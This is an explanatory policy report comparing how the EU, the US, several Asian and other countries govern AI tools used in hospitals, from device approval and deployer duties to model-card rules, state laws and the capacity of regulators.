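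This debate is mostly about developers, but moving medical devices to Section B could affect hospitals more. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to products in Section B, and Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not. Device law might not fill this gap, because it generally doesn't regulate how healthcare professionals use a device. When the EU moved machinery, it ordered the Commission to copy the requirements for the AI system and several developer duties into machinery law, but not the deployer's duties. If devices follow the same pattern, hospitals would lose their specific obligations to assign trained overseers and keep logs for most medical AI. The argument that the two laws duplicate each other is reasonable for technical files, but it doesn't justify dropping duties that appear in only one of them.

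### Italy's addition

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, applies to hospitals before the high-risk parts of the AI Act do. Article 7 allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment but leaves the decision to the doctor. Patients have a right to know when AI is used, and health services may not use AI to select who gets care on discriminatory grounds. The law also calls for periodic checks and updates of AI systems in health care to minimize errors.

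These rules apply whatever a tool's device class and whether or not it is on the EU's list. So an Italian patient can expect to be told about the CT triage tool, which Article 26 would not guarantee. But the law is much less precise than the AI Act, and doesn't specify how often a hospital must check a tool or what error rate is too high.

### South Korea

South Korea has one law for medical software and another for AI across the economy. The Digital Medical Products Act, in force since January 2025, covers digital products with a medical purpose, which need clearance under rules administered by the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI for systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields, including health care and medical devices.

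A business that supplies high-impact AI must plan how to manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of these measures. It must also tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI. As passed, the Act set a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far below the EU's maximum, for failing to give that notice or ignoring an order to correct a breach. The grace period that BSA describes has suspended penalties for many provisions.

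South Korea's AI Basic Act is less clear than the EU's rules about where hospitals stand. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A hospital that uses a purchased CT tool in its own radiology department looks more like a user, to whom the supplier owes duties, but a hospital that offers patients its own symptom checker could count as a supplier. The country's medical products law prevails where it overlaps with the Act, so the manufacturer keeps the main obligations for most approved devices.

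### China

Chinese device rules depend on what data the software uses and what it does with them. Under the device regulator's 2021 classification guidelines, AI that analyses data from medical devices, such as scans, is a device if this is its core function and it serves a medical purpose. If it also helps doctors reach a decision, and its algorithm is not yet well established in medical use, it is in class III, the highest class. Software that works only on a patient's account of symptoms, or on the written conclusions of test reports, is not a device. Review guidelines from 2022 describe the evidence on data, algorithms and clinical performance that a developer should submit. These review guidelines are formally advice to applicants, but a hospital cannot lawfully buy a device that lacks the required registration.

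The 2023 interim measures on generative AI regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data and label certain generated content, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't cover a hospital that runs a language model internally to draft notes. They probably do cover a hospital that puts a chatbot in its public app.

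The 2022 rules on online diagnosis and treatment from China's health ministry forbid AI from impersonating or replacing a doctor, and ban automatically generated prescriptions. This is more direct than anything in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which requires oversight but doesn't specify which tasks a hospital may hand to software. The Chinese rules were written for online care, so they do not directly cover a doctor on a ward who asks a chatbot which drug to give.

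### The three tools compared

| Tool | EU | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-CT triage tool | High-risk through device law; hospital duties from August 2028, unless an older model is exempt | Needs device clearance; duties mainly on the manufacturer | Needs registration, probably in class III |
| Sepsis alert in the record system | High-risk if it is a device in class IIa or above; not high-risk through device law if the hospital built it under the exemption | Needs device clearance if it has a medical purpose | Probably a device if it analyses readings from monitors and laboratory equipment |
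| General chatbot used by a doctor | Not high-risk unless it acquires a medical or listed purpose; AI literacy duty applies | Supplier must tell users that it is generative AI | Generative AI measures apply to a public service; automatic prescribing banned in online care |

In the EU, a hospital can accidentally turn a general chatbot into a high-risk system. If it sets up the chatbot to rank emergency patients, a use the law lists as high-risk, it takes over the developer's duties. To meet them, it would need technical information that only the original company has. The EU now requires that company to share documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put this in its terms of use, which would leave the hospital with duties it probably couldn't fulfil.

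### What strict law still leaves open

The EU delayed its high-risk rules because, according to the amendment, technical standards were late and national authorities and assessment systems were slow to be established. Standards matter because the Act uses phrases such as "sufficiently representative" without giving a number. A developer that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies. Without such a standard, each developer and notified body has to decide how many patients are enough, of what ages and from how many hospitals.

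The Commission's guidance is also late. It has until 1 August 2027 to explain how developers should combine the AI Act with product law. Its guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026, ten days before the original deadline for listed uses.

Even with finished guidance, some systems would be hard to classify, including those used in breast screening. The Act's high-risk list covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential services, including health care. In draft examples published by the AI Act Service Desk, a system that sends personalised mammogram invitations is high-risk if it also evaluates who is eligible. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care, without deciding their eligibility, can fall outside that entry. A woman whom the software wrongly overlooks may not see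 the difference, since she gets no invitation in either case. The error is arguably harder to discover in the unlisted system, because nobody has formally refused her anything.

Mental health triage raises a similar problem. Osborne Clarke thinks a chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis and directs the response could count as emergency triage. The wording covers emergency patients, so it is doubtful whether it applies to software that ranks patients on a months-long waiting list for therapy, where a wrong ranking can also do serious harm. Such software might still be a medical device if its maker claims it assesses patients. If the maker describes it as an administrative aid, it could count as neither emergency triage nor a medical device, and the hospital would have no duty under Article 26 to monitor which patients it leaves waiting.

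## What governs hospital AI in the United States?

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's, and most federal rules on medical AI apply to the companies that make it. Several agencies regulate parts of medical AI under older legal powers, and states are adding their own laws.

Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, describe the federal roles. The FDA reviews devices before sale. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department (HHS), certifies health record software. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services influence what hospitals adopt through payment and the conditions for taking part in public insurance. HIPAA covers patient data, and the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive claims about AI products. As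 in England, no single body has authority over a tool for its whole life. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has published voluntary guidance on AI.

### What the FDA reviews

The FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh and colleagues. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the agency cleared 295 in 2025 alone, about a fifth of the total, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the cleared devices.

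Trials are scarce mostly because of how the FDA reviews devices. Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of a chest-CT triage tool can usually do this by measuring how accurately the software flags scans whose correct reading is already known. It doesn't have to show that patients do better in hospitals that use the tool. A hospital that wants to know this has to look for published studies or run its own.

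Much decision support software never goes through FDA review. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device if the software meets the four conditions described earlier.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance leaves more software unreviewed than the 2022 guidance it replaced. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy is less secure for developers than the exclusion in the statute, because the FDA can end it by issuing new guidance, while only Congress can change the statute. For hospitals the practical effect is the same, since no regulator has checked the tool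 in either case.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA has begun to ask whether devices that use generative AI, such as those built on language models, need a different kind of review. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public and invited comments until 19 October. The questions cover risk, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards, the general-purpose models inside these devices, and AI agents. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it changes no policy.

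The FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The first axis runs from "non-directive" software, which informs without steering anyone towards an action, to software that directs an action, takes an action under a clinician's supervision, or acts with full autonomy. The second runs from limited to severe harm. A program that summarises patient records would probably be low on the first axis, but it could be high on the second if a doctor relied on a summary that left out a drug allergy.

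The agency bases its approach to testing on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first go through benchmarking, a set of standard tests of its medical knowledge, analysis and safety. Clinical confirmation would follow, in which a developer might run the software on real past cases, run it in the background at a hospital without affecting care, or test it with people playing patients. Benchmarks alone could miss problems that appear only with real users, hospital routines and patients.

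The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, through repeated benchmarking and clinicians' checks on samples of output. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, doubts that it would do so. The agency has suggested this exchange before, in older guidance on other devices, but in her experience has been reluctant to make it. The monitoring might also require new legal powers, which the paper does not discuss. A more basic difficulty, she says, is that the FDA does not explain how to write test criteria for software that can give different answers to the same question. Manufacturers normally derive these criteria from a device's design.

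Closer monitoring after sale would probably mean more work for hospitals, where the devices run. The American Hospital Association sent the FDA its recommendations on the last day for comments, according to its *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Whatever the FDA decides will apply only to medical devices, so it will not cover a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose.

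### The ban on discrimination

One federal rule binds hospitals directly when they use decision support tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance reform, prohibits healthcare providers from discriminating against patients on protected grounds, and a regulation under it requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use variables measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The regulation still applied in autumn 2026, when ONC cited it as a reason for dropping a different rule.

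The duty covers a lot of ordinary software. For example, a hospital that runs Epic's sepsis model has to know that the model uses the patient's age.

Checking for sensitive variables will not identify every biased tool, however. In a letter to the health department, California Department of Justice (2026) describes a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues studied it in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. Race was not an input, so a hospital that checked only for race would have missed the bias. The general ban on discrimination also applies to such a tool, but a hospital has to compare results between groups of patients to discover the problem.

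### How the model card rule came and went

A federal rule requiring that hospitals receive model cards for their predictive tools will end on 28 December 2026, just under two years after it began to apply. A model card is a standard summary of what an AI model is for, what data it learned from, how its developer tested it and where it fails.

ONC introduced the requirement in January 2024 in a regulation called HTI-1. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Special Report*. The rule applied to "predictive decision support interventions", which HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines as technology that supports decisions using models that derive relationships from training data. Examples include sepsis alerts and scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital.

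Certified record software had to make 31 facts about each such tool available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's removal, summarises them: who built the tool and who paid for it, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, how it was validated, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the facts and their risk practices up to date.

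Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified record software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, which concern the exchange of patient data. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software. The requirement to provide the cards was therefore binding in practice, because a company that refused would have risked losing nearly all its hospital customers.

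The rule required disclosure and risk management but set no minimum for accuracy. The performance figures on a card came from tests run by the developer or someone else. Epic's sepsis model performed very differently across hospitals, so a good figure on a card cannot replace local validation, but it gives a hospital something to compare its own results with.

#### The case for removal

On 29 December 2025, two days before the requirement's first anniversary, HHS proposed abolishing the cards. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposal known as HTI-5, argues that most clinicians lack the time and technical background to use the information. HHS said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or edited any of it, or that the cards had led hospitals to remove poor algorithms or test tools on local data. Makers of record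 software had also complained that other technology companies with similar products did not have to provide cards. HHS expected lighter rules to encourage innovation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the change. In August 2022, his office had begun an inquiry into how hospitals address racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how the models worked because vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

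The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. Bonta argues that the government should improve the federal cards if clinicians find them hard to use.

Neither side had much evidence. When HHS pointed to the lack of research on the cards' effects, the cards had existed for less than a year, and studies of hospital practice usually take longer. California's inquiry found that hospitals lacked information, but it began before the cards existed, so it can't show that they supplied it. The coalition's survey has a similar weakness, because people can consider a label important and never read it. Neither the proposal's quoted reasoning nor California's reply includes figures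 on how often hospital staff used the cards.

The complaint about unequal treatment was fair. If a hospital bought its sepsis alert from its record vendor, the vendor had to provide a card. A separate company that sold a competing alert directly to the hospital did not have to, unless it also sought certification. Requiring cards from both companies would have removed the inequality, but ONC sets conditions only for software whose developers seek its certification.

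#### The final rule

ONC published the final version of HTI-5 on 28 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose AI tools, buy them and monitor their safety, rather than for clinicians on a ward.

ONC acknowledged that transparency is valuable but removed the requirement. It said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. The first reason does not address commenters' point that the cards were mainly for other staff.

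The agency scaled back other parts of the rule. It had proposed to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removed 14 and revised seven. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the changes and some of the decisions not to go ahead with others. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion over time, which Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, attributes to lower compliance and testing costs for developers. Only part of that saving can come from the model cards, and the estimate does not cover what hospitals will spend if they have to collect the same information themselves.

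Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Until then, the duty to provide the cards remains formally in force.

The FDA and the anti-discrimination rule leave a good deal uncovered. The FDA does not review decision support that Congress excluded or that the agency has chosen to leave alone. The anti-discrimination rule covers unfair treatment of particular groups, not general accuracy. A readmission score that is equally wrong for everyone could fall outside both. Hospitals must still try to find out which sensitive variables their tools use, but record vendors will no longer have a federal duty to provide the model cards that could help them.

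Hospitals can still ask for the 31 facts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they require these facts in their purchase contracts and again with every update. It also recommends that hospitals monitor the tools themselves, because no federal certification rule will require the developer to do so. A large health system can probably insist on such contract terms, but a small rural hospital with one realistic choice of record vendor may find this much harder.

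### State laws

States have been moving in the opposite direction. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, according to the consultancy Manatt Health, cited in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). By the end of July, governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them into law, or about one in nine, though others may still have been pending.

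The main types of state law regulate different people, and only some of them bind hospitals:

| Type of law | Example | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to patients | California, AB 3030 | A notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, with a way to reach a human; no notice needed if a licensed professional has reviewed the message | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices |
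| Limits on insurers | California, SB 1120 | A doctor or other qualified professional, not AI alone, must decide whether care is medically necessary | Health insurers |
| Limits on AI therapy | Illinois, HB 1806 | No therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use it for administrative and support tasks | Anyone who offers therapy |
| Human review | Texas, SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients about the use | Doctors and other practitioners |

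Under the exception in California's disclosure law, hospitals can either send AI-written messages automatically with a notice, or have a professional read each one first and omit the notice. Review protects patients from errors only if the professional reads carefully, and the law does not specify how long a review should take.

Medicare figures suggest why legislators want people to review insurers' decisions. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The companies that run the system earn part of their pay from the savings on denied care. State insurance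 laws do not govern Medicare, so the pilot does not show whether those laws work.

Older state laws also apply. In 2025, California's attorney general issued advice on how existing law could apply to AI in healthcare. One possible violation is double-booking a patient's appointment because software predicts that this "type of person" is likely to miss it. The University of California, San Francisco had found that one such algorithm double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others. The FDA would not normally review such a tool, because scheduling is not a medical purpose. In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement under existing law with a company over false claims it had made to hospitals about its generative AI.

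Companies that sell nationally must deal with all of these differences. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that with 50 sets of rules, developers might decide that small states are not worth the trouble. This was a prediction, and he has an interest in the argument because his organisation promotes common standards. More uniform laws would not by themselves solve another problem he mentioned, which is that nobody has settled whether a sepsis algorithm needs to be 95% accurate or whether 80% or 70% would do.

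### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing how much of a clinician's work a state can allow AI to do. In a pilot with the company Doctronic, software helps renew existing prescriptions. A pharmacist can usually refill a prescription that is still valid, but a renewal generally needs a licensed prescriber. In areas with few doctors, a patient may wait a long time for an appointment just to continue the same medicine.

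In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended that the state suspend the pilot until further discussion. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to reassess the patient, and it raised safety concerns. Anderson considers renewals a fairly low-risk use of AI, but said they could be dangerous if, for example, a patient's latest blood results might be a reason to change the dose or stop the drug.

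In November 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request. On the FDA's proposed scale, this is software that acts under supervision. The board's objection is weaker at this stage if the practitioner looks at the patient's current condition and does not simply approve what the software has prepared. It would be much stronger if Utah later let the software renew prescriptions alone. Records of how often practitioners reject a renewal, and why, would help the state decide whether to allow this.

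### The three tools under US rules

| Tool | FDA | Other federal rules | State rules, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-CT triage tool | Needs authorisation, because it analyses images | Ban on discrimination | In Texas, disclosure to patients if doctors use it for diagnosis |
| Sepsis alert in the record system | A device in the FDA's view, though many have run without review | Model card until 28 December 2026; hospital must try to identify sensitive variables such as age | The same |
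| General chatbot used by a doctor | Usually no review, as the maker claims no medical purpose | Ban on discrimination; HIPAA if the doctor enters identifiable details | In Texas, disclosure and review of records; in California, a notice on unreviewed clinical messages to patients |

The CT tool has the strongest check before sale, but few federal rules govern how a hospital uses it once it is installed. From August 2028, an EU hospital will have to assign trained overseers and keep logs for such a tool, unless an exemption for older models applies. A US hospital has no equivalent federal duty, though it may face a malpractice claim if poor supervision harms a patient.

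The end of model cards affects the sepsis alert most. If the FDA has not reviewed the alert, the card may have been the only federally required information about how it was trained and tested. From 28 December, a hospital will depend on published studies, its contract and its own tests.

Federal and state rules apply mainly to what the doctor does with the chatbot's answer. That answer may be biased. The California letter describes a 2025 study led by the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai, which gave psychiatric cases to leading language models. Two models left out medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case stated the patient's race, but suggested it when the case did not. Another model suggested guardianship, in which someone else makes decisions for the patient, in depression cases that mentioned race. Newer models may behave differently, but a hospital can test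 for bias only if it knows which chatbots its doctors use.

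## What governs hospital AI elsewhere, where no binding AI law exists?

In most countries without an AI statute, the strongest rules on hospital AI come from medical device law, which applies mainly to developers. Health ministries and hospital authorities have added guidance on how hospitals should use the tools, and in a few places hospitals must follow it. Device law only helps if a regulator can assess software. Many poorer countries have no such regulator, so their hospitals depend on approvals from abroad.

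### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which still use an old EU directive to sort devices into risk classes. Northern Ireland applies the EU's current device law. Much of the new guidance in 2026 concerned AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes.

A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, according to MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Nor is one that drafts a discharge letter or fills in a medication list for the clinician to confirm. A scribe becomes a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or to order tests by itself. Marketing alone can make a scribe a device. In one of the agency's examples, a scribe that only writes summaries is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides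 diagnosis and treatment planning", and it would not be one without that claim.

A faulty summary is equally dangerous whether or not the scribe that wrote it counts as a medical device. For scribes that are not devices, the MHRA refers hospitals to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The guidance says a hospital should appoint a clinical safety officer and follow DCB0160, a national standard for managing the clinical risks of health software. The hospital lists what could go wrong, explains in writing why the product is safe enough to use, and plans how to monitor it. It should also assess the effect on patients' privacy, have staff approve every output, and audit the notes. NHS England wants hospitals to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and to confirm that the software works with different accents. Pilots may last up to four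 months and do not excuse a supplier from any requirement.

NHS England keeps a registry of AI scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete, and it endorses none of them. Under its July 2026 notice, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, hospitals should also look closely at what their scribe can do and ensure it has medical device certification if needed.

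The scribe guidance covers products that a hospital adopts, and NHS England states that it is not meant for people who use unauthorised tools. It therefore does not cover a doctor who privately asks a general chatbot for a diagnosis, and device law usually does not either. A national commission published proposals for change in September 2026, and the government will respond to them, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

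### Singapore

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority regulates AI devices under the Health Products Act, and the health ministry licenses hospitals. The ministry also publishes good-practice guidelines on AI in healthcare, which are not law. It first issued them in 2021 and launched a revised version in March 2026 (Teo, 2026, *Singapore revises healthcare AI guidelines, attains WHO top rating*).

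The revised guidelines set out responsibilities over the whole life of an AI system. In *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State*, delivered that August, Tan (2026) explained why AI agents need more than this. A professional can review an AI-drafted note before it affects the patient. But when software acts by itself, someone has to decide beforehand what it may never do, which decisions people must make, and how to stop it quickly.

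*Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026) compared nine Singaporean documents with a list of nine ethical risks of medical AI. Four were about AI or medical software, and five were codes of conduct for doctors, dentists, nurses, pharmacists and allied health professionals. None of the codes explicitly mentioned the ethical use of AI. The AI guidelines recommended involving everyone affected by a tool, but did not specify who should represent patients or whether patients' objections could delay a purchase. They also gave no advice on when full automation is acceptable. Singapore had no public list of approved AI devices like the one the FDA publishes, so a doctor could not easily check whether a tool was approved.

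The paper came out in May 2026 but appears to assess the 2021 guidelines, and it leaves out generative AI, so the ministry may have already closed some of these gaps. But revising the guidelines would not change the professional codes, which separate councils write. It is also unclear how much clinicians need to work without AI to keep their skills. One public hospital group, the National University Health System, has introduced periods when staff don't use AI, but Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues think the answer depends on the skill and would prefer to know which skills are worth protecting.

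Singapore has also made it easier for public hospitals to build their own tools. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *HSA introduces exemption from manufacturer’s licensing and product registration requirements for AI-SaMD* (2026), selected public healthcare bodies have been able to develop AI devices for public healthcare without a manufacturer's licence or product registration since February 2026, subject to safeguards. The EU's exemption for in-house devices is open to any hospital that meets the conditions, not just selected ones. However, it confines each device to one legal entity, while Singapore appears to allow wider use.

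### Australia

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates AI devices across Australia, and most of them need an entry in a national register. The federal government has abandoned a plan for mandatory guardrails on AI, so the states, which run public hospitals, set most of the AI rules for those hospitals.

Western Australia has the firmest rule of the states considered here. WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* is mandatory for public health providers under the state's Health Services Act 2016. It applies to every use of AI at work, including trials, free software and AI on staff members' own phones.

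Victoria gives hospitals more detail but is less clear about whether they must comply. Victorian Department of Health's *Standards for the use of AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) put AI into three categories:

- AI sold or built for a clinical purpose, such as software that analyses scans, must be on the national register unless the TGA excludes or exempts it. The exemption for low-risk clinical decision support is not open to software that uses AI models to generate its recommendations.
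- AI used for a clinical purpose that its maker did not intend, such as a general chatbot, requires "heightened caution". The hospital should assess the specific use, protect privacy, decide when patients need to consent, and monitor the results. The same applies to clinical AI that the TGA excludes from regulation.
- AI without a clinical purpose, such as software that organises administrative data, poses less risk to patients but still needs testing, trained users and records.

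The standards include an explicit instruction to validate administrative software in the local context, but no equivalent for software that reads scans. This is strange, because administrative software is the least likely to hurt anyone. Hospitals should assess the risks and benefits of any AI before using it, but the specific standard for clinical products covers only their status with the TGA. Victoria's companion documents, available from the Victorian Department of Health's *Artificial Intelligence in Victorian Public Health Services*, cover approval, monitoring and problem reporting, so a careful hospital would probably test scan-reading software anyway.

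The uncertainty about compliance comes from the Victorian Department of Health's *Policy and funding guidelines 2026-27* (2026), which set out what the state expects of the hospitals it funds. The guidelines say that public health services "must" apply relevant digital health standards but "should" apply the department's AI guidance and standards. Yet they also describe the AI standards as minimum requirements "that must be met before any AI solution is used". A hospital manager could reasonably read the AI standards as either mandatory or optional. Federal law backs the register requirement regardless of the state's wording, but much of the advice on chatbots has no similar legal backing. The Victorian standards do not cover private hospitals.

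The department will at least get some information on what hospitals do, because hospitals must assess their own digital maturity every two years or more often, and these assessments will include AI from the 2026–27 round.

*Don't Walk. Run. AI in healthcare* (Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues, 2026) calls for a coordinated national approach. The contrast between Western Australia and Victoria supports this. If a public hospital doctor consults a free chatbot on a personal phone, a mandatory policy applies in Perth, while in Melbourne the hospital has only a list of recommendations.

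### Japan, Canada, Brazil and India

Japan has regulated stand-alone medical software under its main device law since 2014, and manufacturers can have planned updates approved in advance. In 2018 the health ministry advised that a doctor who uses AI to support a diagnosis still makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Neither that advice nor Japan's AI Promotion Act covers how a hospital should check that the software works on its own patients.

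In Canada, the federal health department approves medical devices, while the provinces run the health systems in which hospitals use them. In 2025 the department issued guidance on what manufacturers of machine-learning devices should submit, including how they plan to handle later changes. Federal and provincial governments have agreed on voluntary principles for AI in health. A 2024 Ontario law lets the province set AI requirements for public bodies, including hospitals, through later regulations. Provinces could therefore impose duties on hospitals one by one, without a federal AI law.

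Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, has had a specific rule for software as a medical device since 2022, and a general data protection law covers patient records. Like device law elsewhere, the Anvisa rule mainly covers the product and its manufacturer. An AI bill pending in the lower house would go further by adding duties for AI that assists with diagnosis, which it would treat as high-risk where it could seriously affect a patient.

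India's device rules have covered medical software since 2020. The Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body, published ethical guidelines on AI in 2023 that cover consent, privacy, validation and accountability, and give ethics committees a central role. The health ministry followed in February 2026 with a national strategy for health AI, which sets a direction but imposes no duties on hospitals. The ethical guidelines are easiest to apply to research projects, which ethics committees already review, whereas a hospital that buys a finished product may never put it before a committee.

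The lack of binding AI law may matter less in India now than it will later. Nasir, Siddiqui and Ahmed (2025), in *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective*, report that more than 92% of AI deployments in Indian healthcare were still proofs of concept, or controlled tests of whether a tool is feasible. Research-style review suits such projects. The 92% figure needs checking, though, because the article takes its statistics from other publications and gives both $1.6 billion and $650 billion as the size of India's health AI market at the end of 2025.

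### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates uses licensing to bind hospitals without an AI law. The Dubai Health Authority and Abu Dhabi's Department of Health license the hospitals in their emirates. Abu Dhabi issued a policy on AI in healthcare in 2018, and Dubai issued one in 2021. Both cover safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. Licensed hospitals have to follow their regulator's policy because the regulator also controls their licences. A 2019 federal law also restricts the transfer of health data out of the country, which can rule out a chatbot that processes patient details on foreign servers.

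Licences can be strongly enforced, but these policies are broad. An inspector can ask a hospital whether it uses AI safely, but has no fixed test to apply. Saudi Arabia focuses more on the product. Its Food and Drug Authority regulates medical AI under a device statute and has published specific guidance for developers. This leaves the rules for how hospitals use the tools less defined.

### What a regulator needs before it can assess AI

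A regulator first needs legal power over software, but many older laws on medical products refer only to medicines or physical equipment. It also needs staff who understand clinical studies, statistics and software well enough to question a manufacturer's evidence. These people are scarce everywhere, and a ministry in a poor country has to compete for them with companies that pay far more.

A regulator also needs test data. To check a tool that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays, for instance, it would want X-rays that the developer has never seen, from local patients whose diagnosis a laboratory has confirmed. A country where hospitals keep X-rays on film and records on paper, or cannot confirm most diagnoses, has no such collection.

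After approving an AI tool, the regulator depends on incident reports. A broken ventilator is obvious, but a case of tuberculosis that the software missed looks like any other missed case. Someone has to discover the error, connect it with the tool, record which version the hospital was running, and know where to report it. If these steps don't happen, the regulator will hear of few problems and may wrongly conclude that the tool is safe.

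The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national regulators on four maturity levels. At level 1, only some parts of a regulatory system exist. A level 2 regulator performs some of the essential functions, a level 3 regulator is stable and works well, and a level 4 regulator is advanced and continuously improving. WHO assesses functions such as product approval, inspection, and monitoring after sale.

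The levels apply to particular kinds of product. Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority reached level 3 for medicines and vaccines in 2020, but knowing how to inspect a vaccine supply chain does not qualify a regulator to assess a machine-learning model. No country had reached the top level for medical devices until Singapore did in March 2026, as Teo reported. Even regulators with far more staff, such as the US FDA, are still working out how to assess generative AI.

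### Evidence from low-resource settings

Neupane and Mishra (2025), in *Developing a Responsible AI Framework for Healthcare in Low Resource Countries*, surveyed 85 people in Nepal and Ghana. Just over half were health professionals, and the others included IT experts, regulatory staff and academics. Sixty-one per cent wanted strict guidelines and regulation, 15% wanted moderate regulation, and nobody wanted AI left unregulated. The obstacles respondents named most often were poor knowledge of AI among health workers (65%), weak infrastructure (58%) and a lack of money for AI research (52%). Neupane and Mishra used the answers to draft a framework for responsible AI but have not yet tested it.

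The survey is thin evidence. The paper doesn't separate the results by country, although the two health systems differ, or explain how the researchers selected the 85 people. The answers on regulation add up to only 76%. According to the abstract, 85% of respondents named ethical oversight as a key concern and 72% stressed the need for local governance, but neither number appears in the results. The paper also cites Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study as a systematic review of why AI fails in poorer countries, but that study examined an algorithm in the United States. At best, the survey suggests that these respondents mostly wanted rules, but that the obstacles they mentioned most were not legal.

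Shahid and colleagues looked at low- and middle-income countries more widely. They searched three medical databases and a set of policy reports, screened 1,050 records after removing duplicates, and kept 60 sources. Of these, 25 were mainly about ethics, 17 about regulation and 18 about implementation. They did not grade the quality of the sources because theirs is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have written on a subject.

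Some of the review's statistics are therefore hard to use. According to the abstract, over 60% of AI models in these countries rely on unrepresentative data, but according to the highlights, over 60% of deployed tools rely on data from high-income countries. These claims differ because data from a country's own capital can also be unrepresentative. The review's 7.4% figure for national AI strategies dates from 2022.

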